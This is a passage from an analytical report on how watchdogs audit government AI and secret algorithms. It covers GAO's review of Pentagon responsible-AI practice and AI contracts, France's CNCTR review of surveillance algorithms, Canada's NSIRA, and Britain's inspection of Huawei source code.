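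However, the Comptroller General cannot sue over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the White House budget director can also block a suit over some other records, such as internal deliberations, by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations.

GAO has less power over companies than an inspector general does. GAO can subpoena a company's records only if a law or an agreement with the company already gives it access. Without either, a vendor can withhold its source code from GAO.

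GAO employees who handle an agency's secrets face the same penalties for leaking them as the agency's own staff. In March 2008, 1,000 of GAO's 3,153 employees held Top Secret clearances, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Only 73 of them were also cleared for compartmented intelligence information. These figures are old, but they suggest that only a small share of GAO's staff may be able to look at an intelligence system.

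An agency can also fail to reply. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that some agencies have not answered GAO's questions or even acknowledged that an audit was under way. One agency refused to cooperate for much of 2025, so GAO's analysts looked for answers in public court filings and press releases. The Pentagon, however, did answer GAO's questions about AI.

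### Directive 114 and the intelligence agencies

GAO and the intelligence agencies have argued about access for decades. GAO stopped actively auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the agency did not provide enough information, according to testimony quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. GAO's *Central Intelligence Agency* (2001) reported that the office had broad authority in theory, but had no access to some of the CIA's accounts, could not compel the release of intelligence records, and depended on the agency's goodwill.

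Congress took up the dispute in 2010 but did not settle it. As McClanahan (2023) told Senate appropriators, the law conceded that GAO's access needed clarifying and then left the clarifying to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies that had been resisting. The director's answer was Intelligence Community Directive 114, which ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011) sets out in full. (ODNI is the director's office.)

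Under the directive, intelligence agencies must generally cooperate and give information to GAO staff with the right clearances. They may not refuse access categorically or solely because the national intelligence budget funds a program. An agency that will not release a particular item must look for another way to meet the request and explain any final refusal in writing.

The head of each agency decides what to release, however, and the exceptions are broad. Agencies do not provide information on intelligence sources and methods or on covert action. When GAO audits a "core" intelligence activity, agencies also generally withhold anything the congressional intelligence committees oversee. Core activities include intelligence collection, analysis, "analytical techniques", counterintelligence operations and funding.

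Much AI could fall under these exceptions. A model that picks suspicious calls out of intercepted phone traffic is arguably an analytical technique, and its training data may reveal sources. An agency could therefore tell GAO how many people supervise the model, withhold its error rate, and still comply with the directive.

Gene Dodaro, the Comptroller General at the time, expected the word "core" to cause problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO* quotes his warning that agencies had earlier refused requests based on "a very expansive view" of what counts as intelligence. He still welcomed the directive on the whole because it created a presumption of cooperation. The directive also removed one argument the Justice Department had used to keep GAO out of the FBI's counterterrorism programs, that the intelligence budget paid for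 most of the jobs involved. It is still listed on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page, under a notice that intelligence policies are under review.

The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took part in the Pentagon review, so GAO can at least ask such intelligence agencies how they manage AI.

### Ten projects and 64 plans

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. A year later, the deputy secretary issued a memo with six "tenets" for putting them into practice. The tenets cover governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, how the department develops and buys it, the requirements for each system, cooperation with others, and the workforce. In 2022, the department broke the tenets down into 64 planned actions. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides central guidance, while the military services and defense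 agencies carry out much of the plan.

Officials at that office told GAO in February 2026 that the department had reported 378 uses of AI. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one use each. Some projects recognize targets automatically, and others process surveillance data. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

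Four of the ten respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's tenets. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know. Six had identified risks in using the system in operations. Nine of the ten organizations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps toward carrying out oversight.

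The first of these results is less serious than it sounds. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. Some of the projects were at an early stage. A team can test its system carefully without writing the tenets into its requirements, but it will then find it harder to reject poor work from a supplier.

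The uncertainty about monitoring matters more for a later auditor. Suppose a target-recognition model gets worse in winter because snow covers the vehicles it is meant to identify. If nobody records its outputs and the operators' corrections, an auditor who arrives in spring cannot tell when the errors began or how many there were.

The auditors also found that 29 of the 64 actions in the department's central plans were unfinished in April 2026, almost four years after the department had published them. A 2023 memo had authorized ten posts for responsible AI, including one for an ethicist, but only three were occupied in February 2026. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that while the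 Air Force was building its own oversight structure during this gap, it had trouble finding out what other parts of the department were doing. The council has resumed its meetings but still has no charter.

### How far the ten answers go

GAO warned that its ten cases cannot show how common these problems are across the department. Even if the auditors had drawn the ten projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true share from about 12 to 74 percent. They did not draw them at random, so even this wide range does not apply. Taking one project from each organization gave an agency with two AI projects the same weight as a service with a hundred. Officials thought the true number of projects was probably higher than 378, so nobody had a complete list to sample from.

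The respondents were also reporting on their own work, which makes their unflattering answers more believable than their flattering ones. An official has little to gain from falsely claiming not to know about monitoring. The seven who promised monitoring may well provide it, but a promise in a survey is weak evidence that they will. The answers about risk are hard to interpret, because the six teams that found risks may have had more dangerous systems than the other four or may have looked harder.

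The survey also closed five months before the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which prioritized speed. GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026, but the counts are from the summer of 2025.

### What the audit establishes

The strongest findings are about staffing and plans, because they come from the department's own officials and records and did not require a sample. The public can now see that the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks it set itself. Three people cannot closely monitor hundreds of projects, even if the military services do most of the work.

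But an organization with good paperwork can still have a bad model. For example, one system for spotting tanks might have an oversight board and a monitoring plan but miss three tanks in ten at dusk, while another has neither but misses only one in fifty under the same conditions. A survey about governance would make the first project look better. To compare their accuracy, an auditor would have to run both models on images taken at dusk that neither developer has used for training and for which the right answers are known.

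GAO has criteria for a more thorough audit in the AI accountability framework it published for federal agencies in 2021, which is built around governance, data, performance and monitoring. According to GAO's 2025 testimony, the framework covers a system from design through continuous monitoring in use. The Pentagon survey mostly concerned governance, along with plans for monitoring. An audit of data and performance would need training records, error rates and preferably the model itself. The Netherlands Court of Audit came closer to such an audit when it applied its own framework to nine individual algorithms.

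Two survey answers suggest why such an audit would be difficult at the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said that the tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment, and the Air Force said that its suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Even an auditor with every clearance would face the Air Force's problem, which Houston's school district also had with its teacher scores.

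### The Pentagon's reply

GAO recommended that the department define the council's responsibilities and how often it meets, and that it address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. According to NPR, the department had done neither by October 22, only eight days after publication. It did not tell NPR when it would act.

There is reason to doubt the promise on staffing. Officials had already told the auditors that the responsible AI division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganization, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon has also been slow to act on similar advice before. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, and made three recommendations. In the October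 report, the auditors suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on its AI workforce and on collaboration, which GAO cannot enforce itself and which were still open in May 2026.

### What the contract leaves for the auditor

Six months before the Pentagon report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how agencies buy AI. The auditors studied 13 purchases: four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs, and two at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. They read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials responsible. To choose the military cases, they reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, which an outside researcher could not have done. The 13 cases do not represent all federal purchases, but they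 show how a contract can prevent an audit years later.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used one AI system to assess damage to buildings from aerial images after disasters, but had not obtained the data rights it needed to share the results with state and federal partners. For another system, which helped write local disaster plans, FEMA saved time by using an existing contract, but that contract limited the AI terms it could add, so it could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. If FEMA had wanted an outside laboratory to evaluate these systems, it might have had trouble supplying the first system's outputs or getting the second system's vendor to take part.

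Poor documentation can hinder an audit as much as a lack of access rights. FEMA staff noticed that the damage model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwellings, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but wrote nothing down, so an auditor who relied on the agency's files would have missed the problem. FEMA then chose to keep using the vendor for another year, although the department later said it had retired the system.

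Maven, the geospatial agency's program for finding potential targets in imagery, began without well-defined requirements because the Pentagon wanted the technology quickly. Officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliveries. They have since added performance measures to follow-on contracts. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights for lawyers, contracting staff and program managers, but still wanted more training. The inspector general's evaluation of Maven is classified, so the public knows less about the program's accuracy than about its early contracts.

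Agencies often buy AI as a service, with the vendor supplying the capability and its outputs on an ongoing basis, often from software it runs and updates itself. This is convenient, and the officials who managed some of the most advanced systems thought good service mattered more than the algorithm. But it can make an audit harder. Suppose a vendor replaces its damage model in June, and a county complains in September that the system rated destroyed houses as intact in May. To rerun the May assessment, an auditor needs the old model and the original images, which may no longer exist unless the contract required the vendor to keep them.

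The government's rights to inspect and reuse software also depend on who paid to develop it and whether the product is commercial. An agency that funded the development can often get broader rights than one that bought a finished product. Since 2025, presidential orders have directed agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable. This probably gets them better software sooner, but it may leave auditors with less to examine.

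The Pentagon also uses agreements outside the normal procurement rules, known as other transaction agreements. In July 2025 it signed four with leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Such agreements attract firms that dislike the usual government terms, but they do not always include the standard clauses that help the government oversee a contractor. Officials must decide which protections to include, and GAO had earlier found that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

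To write good protections, an agency needs people who understand the technology. All five agencies that GAO interviewed (the four buyers and the Commerce Department) said they had too little access to them. Veterans Affairs struggled to compare bids for a system that helps process benefit claims. Even specialists have no well-defined, universal tests for AI yet, according to officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of Commerce. An agency that does not know what to measure is unlikely to demand the records that an auditor will later need.

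The White House budget office issued guidance in April 2025 that addresses some of these problems. Under the guidance, agencies should include contract terms on intellectual property, government data and testing, and should be able to evaluate a system for as long as they use it. For independent evaluations, they should use test data that resembles real use and that the vendor cannot access.

The Pentagon's 2022 plan called for its own toolkit of standard contract language on testing, performance monitoring and data rights, which was still under development in September 2025. None of the four buying agencies was systematically recording what it had learned from its purchases. GAO recommended that they start doing so and share useful contract clauses through a common repository, and all four agreed. Better clauses will help with future purchases, but adding inspection rights for systems the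 government has already bought will usually require the vendor's consent, and an agency has much less bargaining power after it has signed.

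## France's surveillance algorithms: a watchdog that examines them before use

In France, an independent commission examines certain surveillance algorithms before the intelligence services can use them, whereas GAO audited the Pentagon's AI projects after they had started. The Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR) studies the design of each algorithm and advises the prime minister whether to allow it. If the commission objects, the algorithm cannot start unless the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rules that it may. None of the American or Dutch auditors could delay a secret system this way. The public knows how many algorithms are running in France but very little about how well they work.

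### A search without a suspect

Parliament created the method in the intelligence law of July 24, 2015, and the rules are in Article L. 851-3 of the Internal Security Code. An algorithm scans connection data, or metadata, as they travel over telephone and internet networks. These data show, for example, which phone contacted which number and when, but not what anybody said. The services are looking for people they have never heard of, so they cannot name a suspect in advance. The commission itself describes the method as an exception to the principle of targeted surveillance, as quoted in *Avis sur le projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire*, a report for the French Senate's law committee (Jourda, 2026).

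A hypothetical rule might flag any phone that first appeared on the network in the past week, has called only two numbers, both on a list from the service, and goes silent after each call. The rule could flag a member of a terrorist cell, but also a tourist with a temporary phone who has called only a taxi driver and a restaurant, both on the list because a suspect once called them.

The real rules are secret. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), a committee of both houses that oversees the services, insists that the algorithms use narrow criteria and are no "black box". Jourda likewise describes them as fixed instructions based on the services' experience. If that is right, an auditor can trace any alert to the rule that caused it. But the article does not expressly forbid a machine-learned model, which would be much harder to check.

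### Two permissions

Only six services may request an algorithm: the foreign and domestic intelligence agencies, two military services, customs intelligence, and Tracfin, which traces illicit money. Designing one takes about 18 months. The requesting service does this with the Groupement interministériel de contrôle (GIC), a unit under the prime minister that will later run the algorithm. CNCTR also takes part, although no law requires it to.

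The service then submits a request, and all the commission's members consider it together before giving the prime minister an opinion. The Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2026-791 programmation militaire* (2026) gives them 30 days, or 45 if the algorithm uses full web addresses. Before August 2026 the limit was 72 hours, which the commission did not keep to, according to Jourda. The prime minister's first authorization specifies the algorithm's parameters and lasts two months, and each renewal lasts four.

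If the prime minister authorizes an algorithm against the commission's advice, a special panel of the Conseil d'État has to rule before the GIC may start it. The prime minister can plead urgency to begin other kinds of surveillance at once, but the law doesn't allow this for algorithms. Before the 2026 law, if the commission missed its deadline, its silence counted as an opinion and the prime minister could go ahead, but a first request now has to go to the Conseil d'État.

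Once the algorithm is running, the service cannot see the data, and the GIC must destroy everything the algorithm does not flag. An alert does not identify the phone's owner. To find out who it is, the service must ask for permission again, and the prime minister or a delegate decides on each alert after another opinion from CNCTR. Jourda explains that this step mainly limits the number of alerts and stops a faulty algorithm from exposing many people. If the request is approved, the GIC identifies the person and collects the data. The service has 60 days to use the data and must then destroy them.

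This division of work is much better than the one in the Dutch SyRI program, where a single inspectorate had several conflicting roles. In France, the service that wants the results does not operate the algorithm. But the GIC answers to the prime minister, who also signs the authorizations, so only the commission and the court are real outsiders.

### What the commission checks

CNCTR has nine members: four members of parliament, four senior judges and a specialist in electronic communications. During the 2020–21 session, one of them told the defense committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that the commission had a staff of about fifteen, hired for their legal and technical skills. The law gives the commission permanent, complete and direct access to the algorithms. From its own offices, it can also look at the data the services obtain after an alert.

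The commission told Jourda that it studies a proposed algorithm's settings and workings, then goes back and forth with the GIC and the service to adjust the settings and sometimes the modeling. The answer she quotes gives no example of a change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the commission has corrected serious faults or minor details.

By the time the commission votes on an algorithm, its staff may have spent a year and a half helping to improve it, and people tend to go easy on work they helped produce. Financial auditors have rules against checking accounts they helped prepare. The commission's early involvement is probably still worth having, because fixing a bad rule on paper is far better than fixing it after it has searched the metadata of much of the country. But it makes it more important for someone who wasn't involved to review the results.

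The commission must also hear about every change to an algorithm and decide which changes matter. Updating a list of phone numbers normally requires no new permission, but adding a new purpose does. In 2026 the Assemblée nationale voted to put any important change through the full procedure at renewal. Jourda's committee removed the clause because it feared that a service would have to wait 45 days to update a list of web addresses used in a cyberattack. The fear is reasonable, but small changes can have large effects. If a service relaxed the invented rule so that only one of the two numbers had to be on the list, the algorithm might flag many times more phones.

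Members of the Assemblée nationale learned in mid-2020 that the services had not used the method until October 2017 and that three algorithms were then running. The government described 2015 and 2016 as years of intense technical work and discussion with the commission. By May 2026 the services had put eight algorithms into operation, and six were still running. Jourda does not explain why the other two stopped.

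Jourda quotes the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement as finding that some of the algorithms had not produced the hoped-for results, though the delegation thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions. In June 2026, Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026) reported that the government had sent the chairs of four parliamentary committees an assessment of the algorithms' use against terrorism.

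The commission's president told Jourda that it was already at the limit of its capacity and that more algorithms would make this worse. In 2022 the commission carried out 121 on-site inspections, covering all surveillance techniques, as well as remote checks. According to Vie publique's *Surveillance des personnes* (2023), it was broadly satisfied with its work that year but already warned that its checks were becoming less effective because the volume of data was growing faster than its resources. Its other duties also take up a great deal of time. In 2024 it gave 14,316 opinions on wiretaps and 5,715 on collecting data from computers, and the second figure was more than double that of 2020.

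### Ten million people and a hundred targets

Suppose an algorithm scans the metadata of 10 million people, of whom 100 are real targets. It catches 99 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

Correct alerts: 0.99 × 100 = 99

False alerts: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

The algorithm correctly ignores 999 out of every 1,000 innocent people, but there are so many innocent people that about 99 percent of the alerts are still wrong. For half of the alerts to be right, the algorithm would have to flag no more than about one innocent person in 100,000.

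An algorithm like this would overwhelm the commission. Each alert requires a separate opinion, and 10,099 opinions would equal about 70 percent of the number the commission issued on wiretaps in 2024. The real algorithms probably raise far fewer alerts, since otherwise the system could hardly function.

A service can get fewer alerts by making the rule stricter, but it will then miss more targets. Suppose the stricter version flags one innocent person in 100,000 and catches 60 of the 100 targets. It raises 160 alerts, of which 60 are correct. This is much better for privacy and for the commission's workload, but 40 targets now go unnoticed instead of one. Anyone who sees only the alerts will think the algorithm is much better, because the alerts don't show the missed targets.

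An auditor therefore needs to know about the missed targets as well as the alerts. The following table uses the original version of the example.

| Figure | Value in the example | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms in service | 1 | The public |
| People whose data the algorithm scans | 10 million | CNCTR may be able to estimate it from the data |
| Alerts | 10,099 | CNCTR and the prime minister, when the service asks for a renewal |
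| Correct alerts | 99 | The service estimates it, and CNCTR can check |
| Missed targets | 1 | Nobody directly |

Nobody can count the missed targets because the GIC destroys unflagged data immediately. This protects nearly 10 million people who did nothing wrong, so keeping the data just for an audit would be a bad idea. The 2026 law gives the commission access to all the data an algorithm uses, including data that raise no alert. But to find a missed target, the commission would have to look while the algorithm was running and recognize a terrorist the services did not know about.

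An auditor could instead run the algorithm on the old phone records of people whom the services caught by other means. If it flags only 12 of 20 people, it probably misses many others. The test's weakness is that people who were caught may behave differently from those the services are still looking for.

To renew an authorization, a service must report how many alerts the algorithm raised and analyze how relevant they were. The service writes this analysis itself and has an interest in defining "relevant" broadly. It might count the alert about the tourist in the earlier example, because she did call two numbers on the list. The commission can check the analysis against the underlying data if it has time.

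Two months may also be too short to learn much. If a new algorithm raises 20 alerts in that time and none leads anywhere, the true share of useful alerts could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The commission therefore cannot tell whether the algorithm is useless or finds a terrorist once in every seven alerts, which a service might reasonably consider good enough to keep using it.

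The commission has seven days to consider a renewal, up from 24 hours, a change it had requested. But if it misses the deadline, the prime minister can still renew the authorization without its opinion. It seems wrong for the check to be weaker at renewal, when the commission has evidence from real use, than at the first request, when it has only a design to judge. An overworked commission is also more likely to miss the shorter renewal deadline.

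The law does not require anyone to publish the number of alerts or the share that were correct, and Jourda's report includes neither. The commission's annual reports do contain statistics. CNCTR's *7e Rapport d’activité 2022*, for example, covers the number of people under surveillance and the number of opinions on each technique. There is a good case for keeping the rules secret, since a terrorist who knew the invented rule would use an older phone. But he would probably not benefit from learning, for example, that all six algorithms together raised 300 alerts last year and that 20 were useful. The public could use such figures to judge whether the searches were worth it.

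### From terrorism to organized crime

Parliament originally limited the method to counterterrorism and treated it as an experiment. CNCTR's *5e Rapport d'activité 2020* (2021) records that the experiment was extended again in 2020, when the pandemic delayed several legal deadlines. In July 2021 Parliament made the method permanent and allowed algorithms to use full web addresses (URLs). A 2024 law temporarily added national defense and foreign interference to the permitted purposes.

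URLs are much more revealing than a list of phone calls. If someone looks up a disease on a search engine, the address of the results page may contain its name. CNCTR had classed URLs as "mixed" data in January 2016 because they show both how a communication travels and some of its content. But the services wanted them because most communication had moved from the telephone network to the internet, and URLs can also help detect cyberattacks.

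In 2025 Parliament passed a law against drug trafficking that would have extended the algorithms to organized crime. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net sent an outside brief to the Constitutional Council, which can strike down laws before they take effect. The brief, *Contribution extérieure sur la loi* (Levain 2025), drew attention to the law's many surveillance measures. On June 12 the council struck down both the extension and the existing permission to use URLs, which came from the 2021 law. Nobody had asked the council to review that law, but its case law allows it to examine older provisions that a new law amends.

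The council objected that the law let the algorithms search everyone's traffic, including data that might reveal the content of messages, without limiting the kinds of data they could use. Its official commentary, which Jourda quotes, says the ruling did not permanently ban the method or the use of URLs. But Parliament had to set much more precise limits itself and could not rely only on CNCTR for safeguards.

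This goes further than the Dutch judgment on SyRI, which left open whether an independent inspector would have been enough. France had such an inspector, with better access than most, and the Constitutional Council still wanted limits in the law. The council was right, because a commission needs a standard for deciding whether a search is proportionate. Without legal limits, new members could also quietly accept what their predecessors had refused.

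Parliament tried again in August 2026. According to the Journal officiel, an algorithm may use a URL if this is strictly necessary and the address falls into one of three categories. The first covers addresses that lead to material related to a threat, such as a page on a terrorist group's website. The second covers addresses that lead to material when there are serious reasons to think people use it for such a threat. Jourda's examples of this include searches with revealing keywords. The third covers addresses that themselves have technical features of a threat, such as those of a known type of cyberattack. The services said that they could not separate the parts of a URL that reveal content from the rest.

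Even with these limits, the middle category could catch many innocent people. Journalists, students and worried parents may type the same keywords as future attackers, and they far outnumber them.

The new law also allows algorithms to look for serious organized crime involving drugs, weapons or explosives, and for the laundering of its proceeds. Traffickers are presumably more common than terrorists. If the same invented algorithm looked for 10,000 targets among 10 million people, it would raise 9,900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about half of its alerts would be right. An algorithm can therefore appear 50 times more accurate just because its targets are more common. The invented algorithm would still flag nearly 10,000 innocent people, and the commission would have to give almost 20,000 opinions.

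Permission to use the algorithms for purposes other than terrorism ends on July 1, 2029. The government must report to Parliament on these uses by January 1 of that year and give the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement a version that describes the algorithms. Members of Parliament could use this deadline to demand the alert figures before deciding whether to extend the law.

### Canada reviews after the fact

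Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) mainly examines what the security services have already done. Its founding law of 2019 entitles it to timely access to any information that a government department holds or controls, including classified and legally privileged material, with the main exception of cabinet secrets. The right does not extend to suppliers, so NSIRA may have trouble getting a vendor's source code if the department never received a copy. A US inspector general could subpoena the vendor.

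A reviewer that examines a system after it has been used can study what it did in practice, including mistakes that nobody could have predicted from the design. Such a reviewer does not have to defend its own earlier advice, and it can also look for systems that no one submitted for approval. For example, Article L. 851-3 covers only algorithms that run on communications companies' networks, so a French service that uses AI to translate or rank messages it has already intercepted does not have to go through the article's approval procedure.

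When a watchdog reviews a system only after it has been used, the harm may already have happened. If a faulty algorithm has led the police to the wrong person, a good report two years later will help other people more than it helps that person. The evidence may also be gone. French law requires the service to destroy the data within two months of an alert, so a reviewer who arrived a year later could not examine it. NSIRA also cannot delay a system as CNCTR can, because it can only make recommendations.

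France's commission reviews algorithms before use and also looks at real results whenever a service asks for a renewal. The Canadian approach could still help, because its reviewers can compare several agencies at once and ask whether the whole system makes sense.

NSIRA is now trying this with AI. Its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers AI in national security and intelligence activities. The review's web page, last updated on December 10, 2025, links to a letter of notification and lists the review as in progress. NSIRA does not appear to have published any findings since then.

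## Reading secret code on guarded premises: Huawei, Palantir and the EU AI Act

The French commission examines algorithms that the state designed for its own use. Inspection is harder when a private company owns the code, especially a foreign company that the government does not fully trust. One solution is to have vetted inspectors read the code in a guarded building and release only their conclusions. Britain began doing this in 2010 with equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer. Bavaria ordered a code inspection before its police started using software from the American company Palantir. The EU AI Act contains a similar rule for the files of police and migration authorities.

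### Huawei paid, and GCHQ vetted the staff

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. British phone companies had built Huawei's equipment into their networks, and the government wanted to know about any weaknesses an attacker could use. Huawei agreed to supply the center with its products and their source code. It also employed the center's staff and paid all its costs.

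Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee disliked this arrangement. According to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BTs Chinese Kit* (2013), the committee saw a risk of Huawei "effectively policing themselves" and wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to take over the center. After a review, the prime minister's national security adviser, Kim Darroch, decided that the staff should remain Huawei employees. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) gives his reasons. Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder to show their code to anyone outside the company. As employees, the center's staff also had full access to Huawei's engineers. And if GCHQ came between Huawei and its British customers, taxpayers might have to pay for any commercial damage.

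Darroch was probably right. The teachers' expert in Houston was independent but had too little access to check even one score. The Banbury inspectors had far better access because they worked for the company, so the government had to protect their independence in other ways.

It did this mainly through GCHQ. Every employee needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that British intelligence officers hold, and GCHQ could veto anyone by refusing it. After Darroch's review, GCHQ also took the lead in choosing the center's senior managers. New recruits worked under escort for about six months until their clearance came through. Three failed the vetting in 2017 and one in 2018, and the center removed them. By the end of 2018, the center had 38 staff.

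### Auditing the inspectors

The government also set up an Oversight Board in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Civil servants and phone companies filled most of the other seats. The board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ had the final say, so Huawei could dispute a report on its failings but could not block it.

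Each year the board hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check whether the center was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for this audit, and the auditors held the same clearance as the inspectors. They examined whether the center controlled its own budget, hiring, purchasing, work program and reports, and whether Huawei delivered code and equipment on time.

The auditors found only minor faults. In January 2018 they reported some missing approvals, and they had trouble verifying whether the center had kept to its budget. A year later their main complaint was that Huawei sometimes missed its deadlines, which were 30 days for source code and 12 weeks for hardware.

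By agreement with the board, however, Ernst & Young's audit did not assess whether the whole arrangement was appropriate, how competent the inspectors were, or who could get into the building and its computers. GCHQ reviewed the inspectors' skills and called them world-class, but it had helped run the scheme from the start, so it was not a neutral judge of how well it worked. The inspectors' findings are better evidence of their independence, since many of the findings were very embarrassing for the company that paid the inspectors.

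The arrangement also depended on Huawei's cooperation. The center's managing director controlled its money and hiring under a letter of authority from the company. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) notes that the letter expired on December 20, 2020, and that Huawei was late in issuing a new one. In the same year, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products for the center to inspect. The oversight board objected to this limit but was still satisfied that the center had operated independently. Even so, an auditor is in a weaker position if it needs a new letter from the audited company every year.

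### What the inspectors found

The center inspected 27 products in 2017. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) praised the center's work but gave "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks from Huawei's equipment. One reason was that Huawei relied on another company's software that would lose its normal support in 2020, although some products containing it would stay in use longer.

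In 2018 the center inspected 39 products and told phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, these included basic mistakes, such as default passwords, and some serious flaws from earlier versions remained in newer ones.

The inspectors also compared two major versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. The second version was supposed to include all of Huawei's improvements. The inspectors counted copies of OpenSSL, a free and widely used program library that encrypts network traffic. A product needs only one up-to-date copy, and each extra copy also has to be fixed when someone discovers a flaw. The first version had 70 full copies and 304 partial ones. The second had only 6 full copies and 17 partial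 ones, but it still appeared to contain 10 publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

Another test covered the functions that copy data from one part of a program's memory to another. Unsafe versions of these functions do not check whether the data will fit, so an attacker who sends an oversized message may be able to overwrite adjacent memory and take control of the device. Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe versions. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 11 percent of the direct calls to one group of copying functions and about 22 percent of those to another used unsafe versions.

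In some places, Huawei's programmers had created a function with "safe" in its name that simply ran the unsafe one. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". An auditor with only the documentation would have read that Huawei required safe functions. Even an inspector with the code could have missed the problem by searching for the unsafe functions' names without checking what the "safe" ones did.

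### Is the inspected code the installed code?

A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a device runs. Phone companies install the binary, not the source code. If Huawei gave the center clean source code for a router but sold phone companies a binary with a secret second password, the inspectors could read every line of the source code without finding the password.

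To rule this out, the center wanted to establish binary equivalence. The inspectors would compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary that Huawei had released to its customers. The two files could differ, because a compiler may insert the date and time, for example, but the inspectors would have to be able to explain every difference. A secret password could easily be hidden among a million unexplained differences.

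The center also needed all of the source code, because it's hard to inspect a product properly if some of its code is missing. At first, Huawei extracted only part of the code from its main archives for the inspectors. In 2017 the company delivered the code again, three months ahead of the deadline, and the inspectors found more code in every new package than in the old one. The HCSEC Oversight Board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything.

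Huawei and the center then tried to make the builds of four products repeatable, so that the same source code would produce an equivalent binary every time. By mid-2018 they had succeeded with one, a device for broadband networks. The board expected repeatable builds for all the remaining products by mid-2020.

The next report was much more negative. No British phone company had been able to install the one successful version, because it needed versions of other software that their networks did not have. The center had not finished checking the other three products. Huawei's programmers compiled code on computers that still held files from earlier work. They also used outdated tools, some of which could produce different results from the same code. The NCSC and the center concluded that Huawei would do better to redesign the whole process than to continue product by product.

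The 2019 report therefore did not confirm that Huawei's technology had no backdoors, although the company's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said in Huawei (2019) that it did. The NCSC had written only that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The inspectors could not vouch for binaries that they could not link to the code they had read, and a deliberate backdoor can look just like an ordinary mistake, such as a missing length check.

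Without binary equivalence, the inspectors cannot be sure that their findings apply to the equipment in use. But equivalence does not make a product secure, since a binary that matches its source code also has that code's flaws.

### What the reports changed

The board published a report every year. The 2018, 2019 and 2021 reports had no confidential annex, and the board described them as its full analysis. The American public has learned far less about AI at the National Security Agency. The board could publish so much partly because it left out the details an attacker would need, which the phone companies received directly. Publication was not guaranteed, however, because under the board's terms of reference the national security adviser decided who could see a report.

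The board had no power over what phone companies bought. One company installed a text-messaging system despite problems the center had reported. The company was expected to move to a newer version that the center could evaluate, but had not done so by mid-2018.

Huawei was also slow to act. In 2016 the center reported on how the company managed its code, and Huawei rejected the findings. Two more years of work showed that the problems existed across its product lines. In late 2018 the board asked for a plan to fix just one product, the 4G base station, and Huawei's answer mostly described its existing procedures. The company then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering, but at first gave the board no detailed plan.

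By the end of 2020, Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the center reported that year and had provided eight product builds whose source code the inspectors could easily link to the installed product. It had also promised binary equivalence for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. But the HCSEC Oversight Board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during the year.

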